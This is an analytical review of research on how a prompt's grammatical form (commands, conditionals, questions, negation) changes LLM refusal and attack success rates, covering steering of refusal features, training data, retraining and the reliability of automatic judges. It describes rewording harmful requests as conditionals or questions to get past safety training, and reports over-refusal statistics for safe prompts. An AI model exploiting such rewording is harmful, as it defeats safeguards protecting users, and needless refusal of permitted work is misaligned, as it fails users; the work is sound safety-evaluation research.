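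Gemma 2 2B's refusals of safe prompts fell from 25 for commands to 8 for conditionals. This could mean that the model responds to grammar regardless of content, or that the rewrites made borderline requests sound more innocent. The next section gives more direct evidence from inside the models. A simple improvement would be to have annotators read each version without seeing the original and list what a complete answer would contain. The tester could then repeat the analysis with only those prompts for which the lists agree.

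*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) shows how much the content of a question matters. It replaced requests to carry out research misconduct with questions about whether the action is acceptable. Across eight models, refusals rose by 36 points (95% confidence interval 29.7 to 42.2), from 52% to 88%. In JailbreakBench, by contrast, changing commands into questions reduced refusals.

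These results are compatible because the misconduct study changed the request itself. Someone who asks whether an action is acceptable wants a judgement, not help doing it. The models still recognised at least 94% of the reworded requests as misconduct, so the rewording rarely hid the topic. But a model that replies that the action is unacceptable has answered the question, and a judge might still record a refusal. The fact that a prompt is a question is therefore not enough to predict whether models will refuse it more or less often than a command.

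### Open and closed models

All 16 models have publicly available weights, so the experiment does not estimate the increase for the leading closed commercial models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found the effect of past-tense questions in closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so sensitivity to wording was probably never limited to open models. But those closed models date from 2024, and the tests covered only past-tense and future-tense rewording. GPT-4.1, the newer of the two models in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, is from 2025, but that study did not compare grammatical forms.

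Developers of closed models may have since added more varied examples to their safety training. Their services may also screen prompts with a separate filter, as Anthropic's did in the protein-design test. Testers could send the eight-form benchmark to a closed model through its ordinary interface, because they can calculate ASR@10 from the model's answers alone. The researchers' reasons for choosing open models apply to the other parts of their work, which examine internal activations and training data.

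### Negated prompts

There is very little evidence on how negation affects refusal. The eight forms are all affirmative, and the research on negation mostly measures something else.

Elkins and Chun (2026) come fairly close in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They asked 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, whether they agreed with a proposed decision in each of 14 moral dilemmas. In one version, the people involved "should" take an action, and in another they "should not". The researchers counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so a model with a stable view would have the same endorsement rate in both versions.

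Four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as endorsing the action, so the models agreed with 24% of the affirmative proposals and 23% of the negated ones. On average, they answered almost as if the word "not" were absent. Commercial models were mostly more stable, although agreement between models dropped from 73% to 59% when the proposal was negated.

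Elkins and Chun point out that the scoring exaggerates the problem. Someone who rejects the claim that people should not do something may consider it permissible without recommending it. Human coders who read a sample of responses, and could also record hedging or abstention, found that the automatic score had overcounted endorsement by 38%, but they confirmed that the instability was real.

Elkins and Chun's companion audit of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), again identified negated wording as the main source of inconsistency. For each model and dilemma, they compared endorsement rates across four versions of the proposal and took the difference between the highest and lowest. This difference averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and small open models were 2.2 times as inconsistent as commercial ones. Like the comparison with the worst grammatical form, this measure uses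 only extremes. Two of the four versions also add a goal and a condition, so the average doesn't measure the effect of negation alone. Both audits used 14 dilemmas from the same seven fields, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Both audits concern opinions about what other people should do. A model with inconsistent opinions could still refuse harmful requests consistently. Elkins and Chun say that whether their findings extend to following instructions is a hypothesis their study does not test.

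Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect difficulties with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were almost perfectly accurate on affirmative prompts but significantly worse on negated ones. The word "not" shifted their preferences between the possible answers in a consistent direction, but often by too little to change the final answer. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) used probes to test whether models represent a harmful claim differently from its negation. As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the results for models whose activations had separated harmful claims from safe ones, which suggests those models had used the negation. Neither study measured refusals.

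Adding a negated form to the benchmark of Klerings and colleagues would be harder than adding another tense, because negation can reverse a prompt's label. The harmful and safe claims that Sadiekh and colleagues compare often differ only in the word "not". A negated command may tell the model not to do the harmful thing, leaving nothing to refuse. But a negated question such as "Shouldn't the letter include a greeting?" calls for much the same information as the affirmative version, so its label would usually stay the same. A tester would have to relabel every negated prompt and compare it with affirmative prompts that have the same label. Otherwise, a drop in refusals after adding "not" could be a correct response to prompts that had become safe.

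## Why refusal depends on grammar: model internals and training data

The probe results suggest that models represent harm about equally well whatever a request's grammatical form, so their uneven refusals probably have another cause. Klerings and colleagues looked for that cause inside the models and then in training data.

### Finding features that drive refusal

Each layer of a model adds its output to a running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. Earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. They obtained it by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is the residual stream, the strength of the refusal signal is

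R = r · x

Klerings and colleagues used the existing refusal direction from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B to investigate what raises R in layers 1 to 5. They chose these layers because early layers typically encode grammar.

An activation vector mixes many concepts, which makes it hard to tell which property of a prompt is responsible. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, approximates each vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

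x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ is its activation, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the activations at zero for any given input, so each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. An LLM wrote a label for each feature, but the labels are only approximate.

To rank the features, the researchers computed the gradient ∇R, which points in the direction in which a small change to an early vector would raise R fastest. A feature's score is its agreement with the gradient:

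Scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

They averaged the scores over harmful conditionals that Gemma had answered. These prompts are close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where strengthening the right feature could change the outcome. The method comes from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), which found that a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on the refusal of a prompt about hugging.

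Klerings and colleagues added a filter for grammar. They compared each feature's average activation on commands, taken from television scripts and Wikipedia discussions, with its average on conditionals from a general English corpus. In each layer, they kept the 50 highest-scoring features that were more active on commands, then manually selected those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. Some manual selection is probably unavoidable. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, for Gemma, a related ranking method often put features unrelated to harm or refusal at the top, such as "creativity" or "programming syntax". The filter is also imperfect because the commands and conditionals came from different kinds of text and differ in more than grammar.

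The last step, steering, tests whether a feature affects refusal. The researchers added a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token of the prompt and let the model answer. They chose the multiple by trying a range of values and measuring R. Very large values lowered R again, probably because they corrupted the model's representation of the prompt.

### The effect of steering

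The strongest feature, in layer 5, has the label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". When Klerings and colleagues strengthened this feature, Gemma 2 2B refused all 97 harmful prompts it had previously answered. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in 18.2% of cases on average. Strengthening the imperative feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the safe prompts it had answered, depending on their form. Weakening the feature reduced refusals by a smaller amount, and the model still refused most of the harmful commands it had refused before.

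This shows that the feature can cause refusals. It is weaker evidence that the feature explains refusals in ordinary use, because the researchers added it to every token at 1.5 times its maximum activation. The random features are also a weak control. They show that an arbitrary change has much less effect, but the researchers had chosen the imperative feature for its influence on R and tuned the strength to suit it. Features with equally high scores but no connection to grammar would be a better comparison.

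It is also unclear whether the feature represents the imperative mood or something broader. Steering eight other features in the same way produced refusals in 78% to 98% of the answered harmful prompts. Two of these features respond to phrases with "how to" and one to requests for information, all of which are common in questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening features labelled "instructions" and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions" led to refusals in 97% and 98% of cases. The models may therefore be reacting to signs that a user wants instructions. Such signs are usually present in commands but often missing from hypothetical questions.

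### Whether refusal requires both harm and a command

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft AND-gate, meaning it depends on harmful content and command syntax together. They conclude that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal".

Command syntax is neither sufficient nor necessary for refusal. The tested models almost never refused everyday commands. Before any steering, Gemma 2 2B refused 86% of the harmful prompts that were not commands, and GPT-4 refused nearly all of XSTest's unsafe questions. Even a harmless question can lead to a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

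A simple additive model fits these results better. Suppose that the model refuses when

H + C > T

where H is the strength of the harm signal, C is the contribution of grammar and T is a threshold. If T is 10 and a command adds 3 more than a question does, a request with H = 9 is refused only as a command. One with H = 12 is refused in both forms, and one with H = 1 in neither. Steering raises C, which pushes borderline requests over the threshold. JailbreakBench's safe prompts resemble harmful ones, so it makes sense that many of them crossed it too.

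Under the additive model, enough steering would make Gemma refuse even an everyday request, such as one to explain how to bake bread, whereas under a strict AND-gate it would still answer. Klerings and colleagues tested everyday requests only without steering, so their results don't show which prediction is correct.

### Sentence types in post-training data

Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then train the model using comparisons or ratings of answers (preference tuning) and automatic rewards (reinforcement learning).

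Klerings and colleagues examined the published post-training data of three model families. They used an automatic parser to classify the last sentence of each English user prompt as a command or a question. The table gives the share of commands, and the rest are questions.

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
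| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the prompts were in the active voice. The parser separated commands from questions almost perfectly in the reworded JailbreakBench prompts (F1 of 0.999), but those are short, clean sentences, and it may do worse on long or untidy prompts. Because the analysis uses only two categories, it can't show how rare conditionals and statements are.

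Commands dominate the data, but their share doesn't explain the differences between models. Apertus has the lowest share of commands in its supervised fine-tuning data, yet Apertus 8B had the largest increase in ASR@10 of the 16 models. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 refused some forms less reliably than others, even though their safety examples were more balanced than the rest of their data. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the other training data outweighed the safety examples. Both families already showed the gap between forms after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

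A controlled experiment shows that models can learn a connection between sentence structure and content. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 examples that linked pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, a sequence of parts of speech. The models then had to complete pairs in sentences that used either the subject area's own pattern or one from another area.

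With the usual pattern, the instruction-tuned models were 92% to 94% accurate. With a pattern from another area, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the largest model did worst. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern left accuracy at 90% or higher, but filling the pattern with random words reduced it to between 13% and 24%. The models had therefore learned to rely partly on sentence structure.

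Shaib and colleagues also looked for this dependence in models they had not trained. They replaced words with synonyms in instructions for classifying the sentiment of short texts. GPT-4o was 69% accurate with familiar patterns and 36% with others, while Llama 4 Maverick was 33% accurate with both. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already given the right answer with it, so some of the gap comes from how they chose the patterns. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on this data.

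The evidence on refusal from Shaib and colleagues is mixed. They combined 1,000 harmful requests with sentence patterns from other training tasks and measured how often OLMo 2 7B refused. The model refused 40% of the original requests. Patterns from one kind of task lowered the refusal rate in nine of ten conditions, but patterns from mathematics tasks raised it in eight of ten. Shaib and colleagues nevertheless describe the mathematics patterns as lowering refusals too. Adding the patterns also changed the length and content of the prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

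### Retraining with more varied grammar

Klerings and colleagues tested the role of training data by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. They used a tenth of Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data and reduced the share of safety examples from 10% to 1%, because a larger share made the model refuse too much. They trained three versions: one without safety examples, one whose safety prompts were all commands, and one whose safety prompts Llama 3.3 70B had reworded in various grammatical forms. The rest of the data stayed the same. The table gives each version's ASR@10 on the harmful JailbreakBench prompts, with averages calculated from the eight rates.

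| Form of test prompt | No safety examples | Command-only safety examples | Varied safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |
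| Average | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Safety training on commands generalised well to statements but hardly at all to conditionals. Training on varied examples cut the attack success rate (ASR@10) for conditionals from 85% to 8%. The worst-case rate fell only to 23%, because commands became the worst form after retraining, although Klerings and colleagues describe the drop to 8% as the worst-case reduction. They suggest that commands got worse because the model saw fewer refusals of commands, while most of its other training data still rewarded following them.

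This is good evidence that the grammar of safety examples affects refusal, because nothing else in the training data changed. It doesn't establish how much of the problem in released models has the same cause. The safety data used for comparison consisted entirely of commands, whereas Tulu 3's actual safety data is more balanced. The experiment also omitted preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

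Training on varied safety examples had little effect on general ability. Compared with the command-only version, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose from 56.9% to 59.5% on GSM8K. Scores for following instructions and common-sense reasoning rose slightly. The researchers do not report how often the retrained models refused safe prompts. The higher attack success rate for commands suggests that the varied examples did not make the model refuse more of everything, but they could still have made it too cautious with questions and conditionals.

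### What a command-heavy test would show

When tested only on commands, the model trained on varied safety examples has an ASR@10 of 23%, compared with 0% for the model whose safety examples were all commands. A tester who used only commands would therefore reject the varied training, even though it reduced the average across all eight forms from 41% to 12%.

Adding a few questions would not be enough to correct this. Suppose that a benchmark has a share *q* of questions, split equally among the four question forms, and that the rest are commands. The command-only version answers 46.25% of harmful questions on average, and the varied version 11%, so their rates are

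Command-only version: 46.25q

Varied version: 23(1 − q) + 11q

If 16% of the benchmark were questions, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, the results would be 7.4% and 21.1%. The varied version does better only when questions make up more than about 39% of the benchmark. Five of the eight training mixes in the table of sentence types would therefore produce the wrong ranking by a clear margin, and the two with about 60% commands would be close to a tie. The remaining mix, with 73% commands, would also favour the command-only version.

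A test set with the same mix of sentence types as the training data thus gives the most weight to the type the model was trained most to refuse. A test set of only commands can't show whether refusal depends on grammar. If the set also includes some questions, separate refusal rates for commands and questions can show the dependence, but the overall rate may not.

### Harmless features of harmful examples

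Every harmful training prompt also has harmless features, including its grammar, and a model may learn to associate these with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such features refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. To study them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest, such as a request to create a video or the words "Can you help me". They discarded any result that GPT-4o refused to answer.

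A version of Llama 3 8B without refusal training declined 3.6% of these harmless prompts. After fine-tuning only on harmful prompts and refusals, it declined all the harmless ones. This may only show that a model fine-tuned solely on refusals learns to refuse. It also declined 96% of loose paraphrases that had lost much of the original content.

The results are more informative when the training data includes ordinary safe instructions. With that data, the model declined 71% of the harmless prompts and 45% of the loose paraphrases. Similarity to the harmful training prompts therefore mattered, but the harmless prompts share subjects and vocabulary with them as well as grammar.

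Xue and colleagues then used such prompts as safe training examples, paired with helpful answers. After training with 248 of them, the model refused 56% of JailbreakBench's safe prompts, compared with 96% after training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Its ASR on the harmful prompts was 3% instead of zero. A small set of well-matched safe examples therefore reduced refusals of safe prompts far more than a large set of unrelated ones, but the rate was still well above the 10% measured before safety training. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of these rates may be inaccurate.

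The wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains the risk. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the safety responses between runs. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions after training on both parts, and 71% after training on rationales alone. Its ASR stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on another harmful set. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. Its safe answers rose from 49% to 75%, its ASR on AdvBench from 1% to 4%, and its ASR on the other harmful set from 0% to 6%.

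Kim and Kim tested whether the stock statement attaches refusal to particular words by adding it only to training responses for prompts that contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of safe questions containing "shoot", down from 88%. When they targeted other words instead, that rate stayed at 88% or higher. The effect was less specific for "money": compliance fell from 60% to 36% when they targeted that word, but it also fell to 42% when they targeted other words. Each rate is based on only 50 questions. Still, the experiment shows that a harmless feature can become a cue for a response it regularly occurs with. Commands could become a cue for refusal in the same way, but Kim and Kim did not vary the grammar of the prompts.

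### Training on the same forms with both labels

Rewording only harmful prompts can turn the new form into a cue for refusal. An obvious remedy is to reword safe prompts in the same way. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* by applying the same seven kinds of framing, such as role-play and translation, to 250 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 500 safe ones from Alpaca. In some runs, the training responses also began by restating the request without its framing.

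The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The harmful prompts come from five altered versions of SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and the safe prompts come from OR-Bench's hard set.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful examples only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With ordinary safe examples | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With safe examples in the same framings | 43.6% | 76.0% |
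| With ordinary safe examples and restated requests | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With safe examples in the same framings and restated requests | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Matching the framings alone did not reduce false refusals. It substantially improved the refusal of harmful prompts only when the responses also restated the request. Balanced training data may therefore not be enough if it gives the model no signal about which part of the prompt should determine its answer.

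Wu and colleagues achieved fewer false refusals by training on several versions of a request together. For each version *i*, they calculated a score sᵢ, which is positive if the model favours words that typically begin a refusal and negative if it favours words that begin an answer. If s̄ is the average score of three versions, the extra training penalty is proportional to

(1/3) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² + γA

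The sum penalises differences between versions of the same request. A, weighted by γ, penalises harmful requests whose average score is not far enough above zero and safe requests whose average score is not far enough below it. Both parts are necessary, because a model could be perfectly consistent by refusing everything. Qwen refused 74.5% of the safe prompts with only the sum and 48.7% with only A. With both, it refused 17.4% of the safe prompts, below its original rate, and 46.7% of the harmful ones.

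The improvement depended on the settings and the model. None of the other settings that Wu and colleagues tried for Qwen brought false refusals below the original rate. On the same safe prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 30.9% to 38.9%, and Mistral 7B's rose by 12.4 points. The method could also group the grammatical forms of a request, but Wu and colleagues tested only framings.

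## Automatic judges and the labels they give to responses

Klerings and colleagues tested 16 models on harmful prompts and collected 128,000 responses, far too many for people to read. Like most researchers, they used an automatic judge to label the responses. The judge's mistakes affect the ASR, and if it makes more mistakes on some grammatical forms than on others, it can create a difference between the forms or hide one.

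### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge checks each response for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that request" and counts any match as a refusal. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it misses refusals that are phrased differently and wrongly labels some answers as refusals because they open with an apology before helping.

Trained classifiers, such as WildGuard or the one released with HarmBench, learn from labelled responses and can recognise refusals whose wording is not on any list. Their accuracy may fall on responses unlike their training data. Another option is to give a general-purpose LLM written definitions of the labels and perhaps a few examples. This requires no training, but the labels then depend on the instructions and the model. Researchers often call both methods "LLM judges", since most of the classifiers are fine-tuned LLMs.

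A response can be harmless without being a refusal, so WildGuard rates both harm and refusal. Some classifiers rate only harm, and a phrase list can detect only refusal. When Klerings and colleagues weakened the imperative feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model stopped refusing 23% of the harmful commands but gave a harmful answer to only 8%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have reported nearly three times as many successes as one that also checked for harm.

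### The WildGuard check

To check WildGuard's reliability, Klerings and colleagues hand-labelled 120 responses to harmful and safe prompts, sampled at random across models and grammatical forms. Their labels matched WildGuard's in 110 cases (91.7%). In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the response a refusal and the human labelled it compliance, and in the tenth the labels were reversed.

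When WildGuard records compliance with a harmful prompt as refusal, it counts a successful attack as a failure, which lowers the ASR. On a safe prompt, the same mistake raises the false refusal rate and leaves the ASR unchanged. Errors in the other direction were too rare to cancel these out, so WildGuard counted eight fewer compliant responses than the humans did, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The paper doesn't say how many of the nine prompts were harmful, and it reports no human check of WildGuard's harm labels, which also affect the ASR.

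The paper also gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

WildGuard's value of 0.834 is possible only if the humans labelled between 61 and 67 of the 120 responses as compliance. If they labelled 64, the middle of that range, WildGuard recognised 55 of the 64 compliant responses (86%) and 55 of the 56 refusals (98%). With so few responses, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 75% to 92% for compliance and 91% to nearly 100% for refusals.

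### How a weighted average hides errors on rare labels

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models refuse hateful requests about some demographic groups more often than about others. They labeled each response as a refusal, compliance or a partial refusal, in which the model carries out the request but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caveat. A hand-checked phrase list classified about 72% of the responses as refusals. Each model then classified its own remaining responses, using definitions and examples.

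Two graduate students independently labelled 500 responses to check this procedure. They agreed with each other on 95.8% of them, but much less often on the rarer labels. Of the responses that at least one student labelled a refusal, both gave that label to 97%. The figure was 79% for compliance and only 49% (17 of 35) for partial refusal. Some of the judge's errors on partial refusals may therefore be due to a vague boundary between the labels.

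The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how the judge's labels compared with the first student's.

| First student's label | Judge: refusal | Judge: partial refusal | Judge: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 420 | 1 | 0 | 421 |
| Partial refusal | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Compliance | 8 | 27 | 19 | 54 |
| Total | 433 | 48 | 19 | 500 |

The judge labelled 87% of the responses as refusals and 3.8% as compliance. The two students labelled 10.8% and 9.2% as compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy note that the judge often mislabelled compliance as partial refusal.

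Their headline figure of about 92% barely reflects this problem. It is a weighted F1. They calculated an F1 for each of the three labels, treating that label as the positive class, and averaged the results in proportion to class size. The next table shows the calculation for the first student. It reproduces the published figure when each label is weighted by how often the judge assigned it.

| Label | F1 | Weight | Contribution |
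|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98.36% | 0.866 | 85.18 |
| Partial refusal | 54.79% | 0.096 | 5.26 |
| Compliance | 52.05% | 0.038 | 1.98 |
| Weighted F1 | | | 92.42% |

Refusals contribute 85 of the 92 points of weighted F1. If the judge had mislabelled every compliant response without affecting the other two F1 scores, the weighted F1 would still have been above 90%. Macro F1, which averages the three scores with equal weight, was 68.4% against the first student's labels and 70.1% against the second's.

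A judge that labeled every response a refusal would have a macro F1 of 30%, but its weighted F1 would be 77% even with the first student's class sizes as weights. Weighted F1 can be useful for estimating performance on a typical mix of responses, which is why Khorramrouz and Levy prefer it. But an ASR depends on the rare responses in which the model didn't refuse, and these count for little in weighted F1.

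The phrase list also raises the overall accuracy, which is about 92%. If the 500 responses are typical and the list made no mistakes, the models classified only about 140 of them, and all 41 disagreements with the first student are among those 140. The models' accuracy on these harder responses would then be about 71%.

Despite these errors, the judge could be acceptable if partial refusals count as successes, but it could be very poor if only full compliance counts. Under the first definition, it found 66 of the first student's 79 successes (84%) and wrongly counted one refusal as a success. Under the second, it found 19 of 54 (35%).

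### Correcting the measured rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the ASR for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here, a successful attack is the positive class. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failures that it recognises. The observed rate combines the successes it finds with the failures it mistakes for successes:

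Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J for the judge. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.98, close to the estimates from the WildGuard check. An observed ASR of 40% is then corrected to 0.38 / 0.83 = 45.8%, which means the judge undercounted successful attacks. An observed ASR of 5% is corrected to 0.03 / 0.83 = 3.6%, which means it overcounted them.

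The direction changes because a low true rate leaves few successes to miss and many failures to mislabel. The two kinds of error balance when the true rate is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) = 0.02 / 0.17 = 11.8%

The raw ASR is too high below this point and too low above it. The nine-to-one split in the WildGuard check therefore does not mean that the judge understates every ASR. Humans had labelled about half of the responses in that check as compliant, whereas well-trained models comply with a much smaller share of harmful commands.

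When the ASR is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, and WildGuard's estimated specificity of 98% is based on a single error. If the true specificity were 91%, the bottom of the confidence interval, a model that refused everything would get a measured ASR of 9%. Correcting an observed ASR of 5% would then give a negative number, which testers usually replace with zero. If specificity were close to 100%, the corrected rate would be slightly above 5%. The check is therefore too small to show whether a low observed ASR overstates or understates the true rate.

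The formula is for single responses and does not apply directly to ASR@10. If a judge has a specificity of 0.98 and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of labeling at least one response a success when the model refuses a prompt ten times. Missed successes matter less over ten attempts, because the judge has to miss every harmful response. If three of the ten responses are harmful, it will miss all three only 0.3% of the time. A judge that lowers the ASR on single responses could therefore raise ASR@10. To correct ASR@10, a tester would need human labels for complete sets of ten responses.

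### Judge accuracy by attack, model and topic

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger human check, with 6,642 labelled responses. The researchers ran five attacks, including plain requests, on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Annotators rated each response on a scale:

1. explicit refusal
2. indirect refusal, where the model seems to engage but avoids the request
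3. partial compliance
4. compliance with reservations
5. full compliance

Responses at levels 3 to 5 counted as harmful, even if their instructions wouldn't work. The scale therefore measures willingness to comply more than actual danger, and a judge that checks for usable information could label the same response differently without being wrong.

The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the model, attack and topic. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 3 27B's.

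To save on labelling, the researchers only used responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already rated as harmful. This removed most of the clear refusals, which are the easiest responses to classify, so the figures don't show that judges are no better than chance in general. The low accuracy applies to apparent successes, which judges are most likely to misclassify. The sample also contains no successes that StrongREJECT missed, just as a set of only harmful prompts contains no false refusals. It can therefore show that a judge inflates the ASR, but not that a judge deflates it.

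Within these limits, the inflation was severe. Humans rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 apparent successes (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to 1,437, but seems to have swapped the two percentages.) The inflation was especially serious for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and so gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, its ASR fell from the highest to the lowest after correction.

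That correction multiplied the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that are real. This removes false successes but doesn't add back missed ones, so it can only lower the rate. In the earlier example, where the true ASR was 45.8% and the observed ASR was 40%, the correction would give 38.9%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

Using several judges may not help much either, because for some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges classify most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. But this subset no longer represents the original 100 requests, and if responses to one sentence type are harder to judge, the selection could remove that type.

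The study doesn't compare grammatical forms, but it gives reasons to think they could matter. It cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If models answer commands with finished texts and hypothetical questions with cautious general discussion, a judge sensitive to tone will probably judge one more accurately than the other.

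Other results from Klerings and colleagues suggest that WildGuard's accuracy varies with the type of prompt and response. If it mislabelled 15% of compliant responses everywhere, models would appear to refuse about 15% of everyday requests, but the measured rate was at most 1%. Similarly, the model whose safety examples were all commands had an ASR@10 of zero on commands, which means no recorded success in 1,000 responses. A false success rate of 2% would have produced about 20 false successes, although the additional check for harm may have removed some.

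### Why one correction may not fit every sentence type

If a judge is equally accurate on all sentence types, its errors shrink the differences between them but don't change their order. With a J of 0.83, a true gap of 20 points between commands and conditionals appears as 16.6 points, and the correction restores it.

This no longer holds if accuracy varies between sentence types. Suppose specificity is 0.98 throughout, but sensitivity is 0.95 for responses to commands and 0.75 for responses to conditionals. A tester who checked equal numbers of successful responses to each would estimate a combined sensitivity of 0.85.

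| | Commands | Conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Measured ASR | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| After one shared correction | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| After separate corrections | 20.0% | 24.0% |

The judge reverses the order, and the shared correction makes the false gap slightly wider. When specificity is the same for all types, the shared correction gives

Corrected rate = true rate × (J for that type / J used in the correction)

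Types that the judge handles better than average come out too high, and the others too low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The study covers exam answers rather than refusals, and the judge's accuracy differed between two models rather than between sentence types, but the algebra is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

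Separate corrections removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Dividing by a J close to zero magnifies every random error. Another method that Fiedler tested, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled success rate for each model and adjusts it using the judge's labels:

Estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

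The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge has little influence. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its margin of 14.9 points was too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between groups, both with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that excludes zero is a strong warning against a shared correction, but the correction may be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

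For sentence types, the equivalent is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each type, correct each rate, and then combine them with the intended weights. Lee and colleagues suggest this kind of separate correction for any feature that affects the judge, such as the length of a response. Their formula for the variance shows how much labelling it requires:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

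Here, p is the observed rate among n responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. Humans labelled m₁ responses as successes and m₀ as failures.

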